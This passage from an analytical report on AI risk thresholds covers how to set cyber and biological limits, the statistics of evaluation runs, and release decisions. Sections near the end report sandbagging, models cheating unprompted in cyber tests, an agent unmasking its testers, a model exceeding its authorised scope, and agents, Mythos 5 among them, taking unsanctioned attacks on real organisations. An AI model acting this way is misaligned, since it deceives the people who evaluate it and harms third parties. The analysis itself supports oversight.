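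Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that appears to allow too much risk if the capability has large benefits or the risk estimate looks unreliable. This is reasonable if the company must publish its reasons before it sees the test results. To make estimates harder to manipulate, they also suggest having separate assessors each estimate the added risk at one stage of an attack, such as acquiring or releasing a biological weapon, so that none of them controls the total.

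### Working backwards from a harm limit

An analyst derives a capability threshold from a harm limit by running the risk model in reverse. In the ransomware example, the limit is $50 million of extra harm a year, and joint tests found that 30% of criminal groups got past both the host's and the agent company's monitoring.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra harm the product could do without monitoring | $50m ÷ 30% | $167m |
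| Total harm, including the baseline | $100m + $167m | $267m |
| Highest acceptable chance of success | $267m ÷ (15,000 attempts × $200,000) | 8.9% |
| Highest acceptable chance of entry | 8.9% ÷ (50% × 50%) | 35.6% |

The experts in the example expected a 32% chance of entry if the AI could solve the third benchmark task, and 38% if it could solve the fourth. The limit therefore falls a little over halfway between the two tasks. A careful company would act earlier, perhaps as soon as its model solved the third task, when the remaining harm would be $42 million, leaving a safety margin of $8 million.

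This margin is too small. If a successful attack cost $250,000 instead of $200,000, the highest acceptable chance of entry would drop to about 31%, and a model that had just solved the third task would be over the limit. If 40% of groups got past the monitoring instead of 30%, the highest acceptable chance would be 30%. The company should therefore act when a model solves the second task, or improve its monitoring. It would also have to recalculate the threshold whenever either company changed its filter, because the acceptable capability level depends on the safeguards in place.

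### The companies' current thresholds

Anterola and colleagues collected the wording that three developers use for their main areas of risk. In summary:

| Company and version | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.2 (April 2026) | None | Lower: significant help for people with basic technical training. Upper: significant help for capable teams towards damage far beyond COVID-19 | Two years' progress in one, if automation is a plausible cause |
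| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks from a general goal | High: helps novices create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Critical: helps experts create dangerous new ones, or does all the engineering itself | A new generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
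| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to cause the same | AI speeds up progress substantially compared with the past |

These documents change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and replaced the version in the table. OpenAI was revising its own document in August, when it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in its Astra model.

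*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reported in January 2026 that Meta based its three cyber thresholds on outcomes: the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, the automated discovery and use of critical flaws before defenders can fix them, and widespread damage from automated fraud. Meta paired each outcome with a scenario and the abilities it would require. One scenario involved flaws that would take human experts at least a month to find on average. At that time, xAI had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but none for cyber, where it relied on its model's refusals.

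None of the wordings in the table includes a probability. Google DeepMind's comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but it doesn't give an amount. Magic's 2024 policy was more specific. One of its thresholds was a tenfold reduction in what it costs a malicious expert to find an unknown flaw or break critical infrastructure.

Companies word their lower biological thresholds similarly but may still apply them differently. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the company's lower threshold. It also wrote that many models already gave significant help on a literal reading of its upper threshold, which was not the reading it had intended. Anterola and colleagues would rather have companies agree on a measurement. For cyber risk, they propose a common trigger based on whether a model ever completes the simulated network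 attack.

### Absolute and marginal limits

An absolute limit caps the total harm from a source, such as all ransomware, while a marginal limit caps the increase that one system causes. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal limits where AI worsens an existing danger. They want companies to state the increase as a number of deaths or dollars rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

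A marginal limit can fail badly if the baseline includes rivals' models. Suppose two agent companies are about to release equally capable products. Either product alone would add $140 million of harm a year, but the second would add nothing because criminals need only one. If each company assumes the other will release, each concludes that its own product adds no harm. Both then release, and annual harm rises by $140 million without either company exceeding a marginal limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly in part because they expect their rivals to. Harm can also rise gradually if each new model only has to be about as safe as the last one on the market.

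A company may still have reason to take rivals into account, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, holding back a similar one may prevent little harm and lose the benefits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its safeguards then, provided that it does so publicly and remains more protective than the rival. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about such constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

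Each of these rules might make sense for one company, but if every company follows them, nobody is responsible for the total risk. A baseline with a fixed date, such as the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's biological threshold, helps because it doesn't rise with each release. But many small increases over a fixed baseline can still add up, so somebody also has to track and limit the total. In the ransomware example, a government could decide that all AI products together may add no more than $300 million a year, and tighten each company's marginal limit as the total approached that figure.

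### Legal reference points

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both define catastrophic risk, in Anterola and colleagues' summary, as a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53's $1 billion refers to a single incident, so it can't be used unchanged as a limit on annual expected harm.

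Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. About 73% of that comes from phishing, email fraud and simple malware, where individual losses are small. For example, they assume that a hijacked account costs $10,000.

A $1 billion limit on annual expected harm would be extremely strict for small crimes. Anterola and colleagues put the cost of these crimes without AI at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The limit would rule out an increase of more than 0.2%, and nobody could detect a change that small. The same limit would be too loose for disasters. If a model had a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, its annual expected harm would be $500 million. It would pass, even though the disaster would be 100 times the size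 in the legal definition.

The definition gives a severity but no numerical probability. A regulator who wanted a risk threshold would have to add one, for example a less than 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident above $1 billion. Small crimes would need a separate limit on their yearly total.

Setting thresholds by the number of deaths causes a similar problem. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic's upper biological threshold concerns harm far worse than COVID-19. Triggers designed for harm on that scale could be reached too late to prevent an attack that kills 60 people. SB 53 doesn't require companies to use the same trigger. According to Anterola and colleagues, the law penalises developers for failing to follow their own frameworks, but not for missing a shared minimum.

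The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers more of a method. Signatories define tiers for each systemic risk, mainly by what a model can do, and must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also keep a safety margin in case tests miss abilities, models improve later or safeguards fail. But each company proposes its own tiers and margin, so two companies can follow the code and still stop at different points.

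The code seems to have widened what OpenAI covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Manipulation isn't one of the three areas in the company's Preparedness Framework, though OpenAI (2026) described that framework in May as the foundation of its approach.

### Who should set thresholds

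If the acceptable level of risk is a value judgement, it matters who makes it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) invited 379 experts, of whom 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. The respondents came from government, business, academia and civil society, and rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

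| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people should set them | 1.08 |
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Risk thresholds should inform release decisions | 1.22 |
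| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| A system above a risk threshold should automatically be barred from release | 0.00 |

The experts clearly rejected the present arrangement, in which companies set their own thresholds. Like Koessler and colleagues, they didn't endorse a strict rule based on risk estimates. But they supported using risk thresholds in release decisions more strongly than using them to set capability thresholds, the use Koessler and colleagues consider more important.

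Their views on how to set a risk threshold were less clear. They mildly favoured borrowing thresholds from other industries (0.61) but agreed more strongly that such thresholds may not suit AI (0.82). They supported an upper and a lower limit, with the ALARP principle applied between them, much as in UK nuclear regulation, but were neutral on whether there should be two tiers of risk thresholds.

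People from the private sector were slightly against basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while everyone else was in favour (0.70). The private-sector group had at most about 25 people, so this difference is only suggestive. The survey also had no question about whether thresholds are a good tool. Schuett also helped write the paper by Koessler and colleagues, and the survey used many of that paper's definitions, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

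### Why automated AI research has a speed limit

AI that automates AI research could cause harm by more than one route. It could make every other danger arrive sooner, before defenders are ready, and could produce models that people understand less well. Nothing like it has happened before, so Anterola and colleagues don't think analysts can model the harm yet. They propose a limit on the speed of progress instead.

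They start from the companies' own thresholds. Anthropic's is twice the normal speed for a year, which gives one extra year of progress. OpenAI's is five times the normal speed for several months. If "several" means three, that is 15 months of progress in three months, which is also one extra year. Google DeepMind's wording has no number, so it fits either. Anterola and colleagues choose OpenAI's version:

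(new score − earlier score) ÷ time between releases ≥ 5 × normal rate, over at least three months

The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and can add new ones when old ones saturate. The normal rate has to come from a fixed period, because if it kept rising with recent progress, a steady acceleration might never trigger the threshold.

Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is a gain of about 44 points a year, which is 2.7 times the normal rate of about 16 for earlier Claude models and well below the trigger.

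The result also shows a weakness in the common threshold. If Anthropic kept up that speed for a year, it would make 1.7 extra years of progress, exceeding the doubling in its own threshold without ever triggering the common one. The two thresholds allow the same extra progress only at the exact speeds and durations they specify. Under the common threshold, progress at between two and five times the normal speed can continue indefinitely.

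A company can also lower its measured speed by delaying publication. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview 90 days later, the ratio would have been 1.6 instead of 2.7 for the same model. Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may have to check what companies have internally. Faster progress could come from more computing power rather than automation, but they reasonably reply that other risks would grow faster whatever the cause.

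A speed limit is a sensible choice when nobody can estimate the harm, because people can at least check the scores and dates. Setting it at five times the normal speed of progress is harder to defend. That number comes from a company's own policy, and Anterola and colleagues chose it because all three companies had in effect already accepted it. It would be better to base the limit on how much time testers and defenders need. At five times the normal speed, a year's progress takes about ten weeks, which is shorter than a laboratory trial of biological uplift. At twice the normal speed, it takes six months, which might be just enough to run the trial and act on the results. By that reasoning, the limit should be much closer to two than to five.

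## Deciding on release from evaluation results

A company that has set a threshold still has to work out whether its model exceeds it. Suppose the agent company will sell its product only to vetted customers if the model has more than a 5% chance of completing a simulated network attack in a single attempt. It runs the test ten times and the model succeeds twice. The observed rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%, so the true rate could be on either side of the threshold.

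This is the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval. Its lower end is the success rate at which two or more successes in ten runs would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which two or fewer would. It assumes that the runs are independent and that the model has the same chance of success in each.

### How many runs a test needs

Ten failures in a row don't rule out a 5% chance of success per run, because a model with that success rate would fail all ten about 60% of the time. To exclude a 5% rate with 95% confidence, the company needs 59 runs without a success, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05. If the model succeeds once, the company needs 93 runs in total. At 100 million tokens per run, 59 runs take 5.9 billion tokens.

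Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of Claude Opus 4.6 (no successes in ten runs) and Claude Opus 4.5 (none in 15) as below 5%, but ten failures exclude only rates above 26%, and 15 exclude only rates above 18%. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it gave Opus 4.5 about 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only about five of up to 100 million. At the larger limit, five failures exclude only rates above 45%.

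Testers can save money by concentrating runs where they are most useful. The AI Security Institute has published a tool called optstop that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. For a release decision, the tester should fix the stopping rule in advance, because a company that stopped whenever the score looked acceptable would make its models seem safer than they are.

### The published results for 2026 models

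AISI has published several results for its 32-step network attack, and some of them seem to conflict:

| Model | When published | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By April | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | By April | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
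| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

(The upper limit for zero successes is 31% here and 26% above because the table uses two-sided intervals.)

The two counts for Mythos Preview come from different checkpoints, which are versions of a model that its developer saves during training. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute received the newer checkpoint after its first report. Anterola and colleagues appear to list the newer checkpoint's 6 out of 10 next to the older one's average of 22 completed steps.

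The rise from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two models with the same 45% success rate would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The improvement is more believable given a second simulation, in which the newer checkpoint completed an attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that no model, including the earlier Mythos, had completed that attack before.

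The discrepancy for GPT-5.5 is harder to resolve. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* both give AISI's first count as 2 out of 10. In May, AISI gave 3 out of 10 without explaining the change. A chart caption in The Decoder names the model as GPT-5.5-Cyber, so AISI may have tested another version, but it may also have repeated or rescored some runs. The third success puts the whole interval above the agent company's 5% threshold, so anyone who cites the result should give its date and the model version.

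### A trigger that one run can set off

Anterola and colleagues propose that every company add safeguards once the lower end of the exact interval for complete network attacks is above zero. Companies would fix in advance the number of runs, the software around the model and a budget of 100 million tokens per run. Anterola and colleagues use the lower end so that the decision won't depend on "a single noisy draw".

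It doesn't achieve this. After one success in n runs, the lower end is:

1 − 0.975<sup>1/n</sup>

After one success in n runs, the lower end of the interval is positive however large n is, at about 0.25% for ten runs and 0.0025% for a thousand. After no successes, it is zero. The rule therefore triggers exactly when the model succeeds at least once, so calculating the interval doesn't change the decision.

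A one-success rule is still defensible, because one genuine success proves that the model can complete the attack. But a single scoring error can trigger the rule, and its strictness depends on the number of runs, which the proposal doesn't specify. A model that succeeds in 1% of runs would trigger the rule in 10% of ten-run tests and 63% of hundred-run tests.

The rule needs a minimum success rate above zero to guard against a chance result. For example, a company could add safeguards once it is 95% confident that the success rate is above 5%. That takes at least three successes in ten runs, or six in fifty.

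| True success rate | Chance that one success in 10 triggers | Chance that 3 in 10 trigger | Chance that 6 in 50 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% | 38% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% | 95% |
| 30% | 97% | 62% | over 99% |

The drawback of this rule is that it can miss models above the minimum success rate. With ten runs, it would miss a model with a 20% success rate, four times the minimum, about 68% of the time. With fifty runs, it would miss such a model only 5% of the time, but it would still miss most models with a 10% rate. GPT-5.5 would have triggered the ten-run version in May but not in April.

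The proposal also includes two higher triggers, one for models that find software flaws on their own and one for models that break into well-defended networks. Anterola and colleagues think AI has already passed the first for open-source software. They cite TitanCA, a group of cooperating AI agents that found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws. They don't give a score at which either trigger would apply, so for now only the lowest trigger is ready for use.

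### Errors that repeat in every run

More runs reduce chance variation, but they don't correct a mistake that affects every run. A tester who gives a model too few tokens will underestimate it even after 59 runs. In one set of tests, AISI limited GPT-5.5 to 2.5 million tokens per task, and the model solved five of the six longest tasks every time. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. AISI uses the low limit to compare models over time, but warns that it understates what they can do. On the network attack, Anterola and colleagues report that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

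The budget for tests that inform a release decision should match what the threat actor could spend. The criminals in the ransomware record have $50,000 to $1 million. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, a run of 100 million tokens costs $500, so even the poorest group could pay for 100 runs. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. A test with a much smaller budget would measure what a group poorer than those in the record could do.

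Capability elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, depends on more than how many tokens the model can use. Testers can also underestimate a model by giving it clumsy instructions, running it with basic software, or mistaking a refusal for an inability. AISI says that its own simple software lowers success rates. A company can estimate the shortfall by giving a second team the same model and a few weeks to beat the first team's score. If the second team raises the success rate from 10% to 30%, the company should assume that a determined criminal might do so too. A failure to improve the score is reassuring only to the extent that the second team was as skilled and patient as the attackers.

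A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed test environment to see what it could find out. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows that a model can find the information it would need to recognise a test, though it doesn't show that the agent would have hidden an ability.

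If a model holds back during evaluation, which is called sandbagging, it could fail fifty-nine runs in a row despite being able to succeed. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as when Claude Mythos 5 took a real attack for a simulation.

Testers can also disagree about what counts as a success, for example when a model cheats. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.4 cheated unprompted in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, so a company can't apply a standard correction to stronger models. It also can't subtract 12.6 percentage points from GPT-5.6 Sol's score, because some of the runs in which it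 cheated may have failed anyway.

In June 2026, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes half the time. More runs would narrow the interval around each estimate but wouldn't reduce the 24-fold gap between the lowest and highest.

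When a model passes a hacking test in a way the testers didn't intend, the scorer should ask, for a release decision, whether the same method would help a criminal. If the model reads the answer from the test's scoring program, the run should count as a failure, because a real victim's network has nothing similar. If it gets in through a security gap the testers left by mistake, the run should probably count as a success, because small firms leave such gaps too. Where the scorers can't agree, the company can calculate the result both ways to see whether the disagreement changes the decision.

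### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose that needlessly restricting a harmless product costs $10 million in lost sales and lost benefits to customers, and wrongly releasing a dangerous one costs $200 million, mostly to victims. If p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, restriction is cheaper on average when:

p × $200m > (1 − p) × $10m

This is true when p is above 10/210, or about 5%. The company should therefore restrict the product even if it thinks the model is probably safe, unless it is about 95% sure. (This 5% is the probability of being over the threshold. The 5% in the agent company's threshold is a success rate, and the two are close only by coincidence.)

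The test result alone doesn't give p, which also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test. Suppose the model is either dangerous and succeeds in 20% of runs, or harmless and succeeds in 1%. If the company starts with a 20% suspicion that its model is dangerous, ten failed runs reduce this to about 3%, and it can release the product. If it starts at 40% because the previous version came close, the same ten failed runs leave 7%, and it should restrict the product.

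The same assumptions, with the 20% starting suspicion, make it possible to compare whole rules before running a test:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always release | 100% | 0% | $40m |
| Restrict after 3 successes in 10 | 68% | under 0.1% | $27m |
| Always restrict | 0% | 100% | $8m |
| Restrict after 1 success in 10 | 11% | 10% | $5m |
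| Restrict after 6 successes in 50 | 5% | under 0.1% | $2m |
| Restrict after 3 successes in 50 | 0.1% | 1% | $0.2m |

These figures exclude the cost of the tests. The rule that requires 95% confidence from ten runs is worse than restricting every product without testing it. The one-success rule from the July proposal does much better because a wrongful release is so harmful, not because of the confidence interval. With fifty runs, the company can ignore one or two successes. Real models can also have success rates between 1% and 20%, so the differences would be smaller in practice.

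Poor elicitation affects p more than a few extra runs do. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its test failed to bring out the model's ability, and a 60% chance that the model is over the threshold if so. This possibility alone adds 6 percentage points to p. That puts the company above its limit however many failures it observes, so it should spend its money on a better test.

A company can make a release look justified by leaving out costs that fall on others. Most of the $200 million cost falls on small firms that never bought the product. If the agent company would lose only $5 million of it, through fines and lost customers, and counted only that loss, it would release at any p below 10/15, or 67%. A regulator should therefore ask which costs the company counted, as well as what it found in its tests.

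### Safety margins and precautionary classification

A safety margin has to cover both the test's errors and the time needed to prepare safeguards. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if safeguards take three months to build, models will handle tasks about 1.6 times as long by the time they are ready. A company that considers eight-hour tasks unacceptable would need to start building safeguards when models can complete tasks of about five hours. If its tests might also understate the length by half, it would need to start when they show about two and a half hours. Even this may be too late, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the trend.

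Google used a margin of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview in 2025. The model passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, and Google said later revisions might reach the full threshold within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommended adequate margins but objected that Google alone had decided where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

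Under precautionary classification, a company treats a finished model as if it had crossed the threshold because it can't rule out that it has. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 for biological risk, while saying that it didn't have "definitive evidence" that the model met its High level. A company following the 5% rule above would act the same way, though OpenAI didn't publish a probability.

The method lets a company add safeguards without first proving that the model is dangerous. But it makes the label less informative, since "High" may mean that a model helps novices make weapons or only that nobody could show that it doesn't. Caution is also much easier when the safeguards are ready and the company can still sell the product than at a threshold where acting on the same doubt would keep the model off the market.

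### How much each form of access reduces harm

A company can often choose a narrower form of release instead of cancelling the product. Anterola and colleagues compare the options with exposure factors. An exposure factor is the AI-enabled harm expected under one form of access, divided by the harm expected under public access. For a model like Mythos Preview, they assume:

| Form of access | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
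|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8bn |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9bn |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3bn |
| Vetted customers | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32bn |
| Internal use | About 0 | Under $0.01bn |

The ranges reflect different attackers. Vetting should exclude nearly all amateurs, but an intelligence agency can pose as a legitimate customer, so the factor for an agency is 90 times the factor for amateurs.

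Each factor has five parts:

exposure = access × remaining ability × speed × missed detection + leakage

Suppose that a tenth of the criminal groups get through the agent company's vetting, that the product still gives them 80% of its help, that usage limits halve the number of attacks, and that monitoring misses 30% of the remaining attacks. Multiplying these figures gives 1.2%. If theft and dishonest employees add 0.3%, the exposure factor is 1.5%. Multiplying is valid only if each figure is estimated given the earlier ones, because safeguards can share a weakness.

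The model in the table would also need a factor of about 1.5% to stay below $1 billion of added harm a year, since 1 ÷ 67.9 is 1.47%. For a limit of $500 million, the target is 0.74%. Anterola and colleagues call these illustrative targets for auditors, and nobody has verified the inputs. The exposure factors are the researchers' assumptions, and the $67.9 billion depends on an estimate of the world's cybercrime losses that could be five times too high or half the true value. The first target could therefore be anywhere from about 0.7% to 7%.

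On these figures, access for vetted customers stays within both limits, with a combined factor of about 0.5%. But half of the remaining harm comes from skilled criminal groups, for which the researchers assume a factor of 0.9%. If that factor were 5%, the total would exceed $1 billion. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore first test whether such groups can pass the vetting, and then how well it excludes amateurs.

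The harm model also fits badly with the proposed trigger. It estimates that public access to an AI model would cause $49.9 billion of harm a year even if the AI model never completed the network attack, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other simple crimes. That is about 50 times the $1 billion limit, yet such an AI model wouldn't set off the trigger. Anterola and colleagues say that the trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures. That protects the trigger from errors in those figures, but a company that relied on it alone would ignore nearly three-quarters of the harm the researchers estimate.

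### Why releasing weights is different

A developer can shut down a model on its own servers, but, as Zhang points out, it can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. An annual exposure factor of 2 doesn't capture this difference. Suppose the agent product adds $140 million of harm a year and the company discovers the danger after three months. If the product runs on a server, the company can shut it down after $35 million of harm. If the weights are public and double the annual harm, and criminals use them for three years before something better replaces them, the total is $840 million, or 24 times as much.

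The standard of proof should rise accordingly. If a wrongful release of weights cost $1 billion and a needless delay still cost $10 million, the company should release the weights only if p is below about 1%. If it delays, it can also still release them later, when it knows more.

Tests before an open-weight release have to cover what the model could do after others modify it. OpenAI tested how well its gpt-oss models resisted tampering before it published their weights in August 2025. According to Zhang, the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical biology questions, and OpenAI's report concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. Other open models performed about as well, so the release added less risk, but it still couldn't be reversed.

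Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. On 26 October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that this filtering was effective and selective in open protein models, but that the effect might not last if someone else trained the models further. Data filtering alone is therefore a weak basis for releasing a model openly, which the developer can't undo.

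### What OpenAI and Anthropic decided

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had similarly capable models but different rules. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk, added safeguards and opened a programme for trusted users. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, yet it didn't release Mythos Preview to the public. This decision was discretionary, though Zhang presents it as an example of a model crossing a high threshold. It was also stricter than the decision OpenAI's rules produced. A company without a threshold may still be careful, but outsiders couldn't have predicted Anthropic's decision or held the company to it.

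OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra shows that a capability level alone doesn't determine whether a model is released. In August, according to Reuters, the company paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet its stricter controls. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

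This can be consistent if the refusals hold, because the decision then depends on residual risk. The most important number is therefore the share of attackers who get past the refusals, which a test of Astra's hacking ability can't measure. There is reason to doubt that the refusals will hold. In February, the AI Security Institute described an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

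Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A threshold for what criminals could do with the model would not have covered this failure. OpenAI made the more cautious choice, but without a published failure rate or limit, outsiders cannot tell how bad the result was or what would be good enough for release.

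Anthropic has treated models as crossing its lower biological threshold when in doubt, but has not done so at the upper threshold, where acting on similar doubts is harder. In May 2025, it treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed the lower threshold as a precaution, and released it with stronger protection against jailbreaks and theft. It has kept that classification for later models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. For the upper threshold, Zhang reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company released the model anyway, and warned that a clear answer might soon be "difficult or impossible" with current methods.

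In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, but judged that the model had not crossed the upper threshold. These statements are compatible because that threshold concerns damage far beyond that of COVID-19, but readers can't check the judgement against a number.

Anthropic's 2026 policy revision made such checks harder. Anterola and colleagues note that version 3.2 no longer names in advance the tests that would show that a model has crossed a biological threshold. A developer should instead make "a compelling argument" that the model doesn't significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. This lets Anthropic use evidence that a fixed test would miss, which is valuable when tests go out of date within months. But it also lets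 the company choose the argument after seeing the results. If the company published a list of findings that would defeat the argument before testing began, it would keep most of the flexibility and remove much of the temptation to fit the argument to the results.

### What should reopen a decision

Evidence published after a release can make the decision wrong, even if no one made a mistake. AISI published its findings about unsanctioned supply-chain attacks 25 days after OpenAI began to release Astra. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version completed such an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber filters were off, so the figure doesn't apply to the public product. But similar attacks could happen if the filters failed, which is a good reason to test them again.

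In a more serious case, the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 23 October it published an analysis of why one of them, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. An incident like this should reopen release decisions for every product that gives the same model similar tools, even if the product has caused no trouble so far.

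Brundage and colleagues suggest combining periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance, with immediate reviews after new releases or serious incidents and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. For the agent product, the company could commit itself to the following before release:

| Event | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The developer supplies a new checkpoint, or the agent gets a new tool | Repeats the network test |
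| Somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on the model | Suspends the ability to run code until it has tested a fix |
| The host or the agent company changes its filter | Repeats the joint test with the same accounts |
| Attacks or losses fall outside the forecast's 90% range | Recalculates expected harm |
| A model with similar abilities becomes downloadable | Recalculates how much harm the restriction still prevents |
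| Six months pass without any of these | Repeats the tests with a larger token budget |

The new-checkpoint rule matters because a model can improve under the same name, as Mythos Preview apparently did. The rule about downloadable models may apply sooner than companies expect. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A company that restricts its product should use those months to help likely victims fix their systems, because the restriction will prevent less harm once open models catch up.

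Frequent checks will also produce false alarms. If the company compares losses with its forecast every month, and each comparison has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. An unusual month should therefore start a review but not automatically end sales. A confirmed jailbreak, however, justifies suspending the code-running feature immediately, because a few days without it would do little harm compared with leaving it open to criminals who have read about the flaw.
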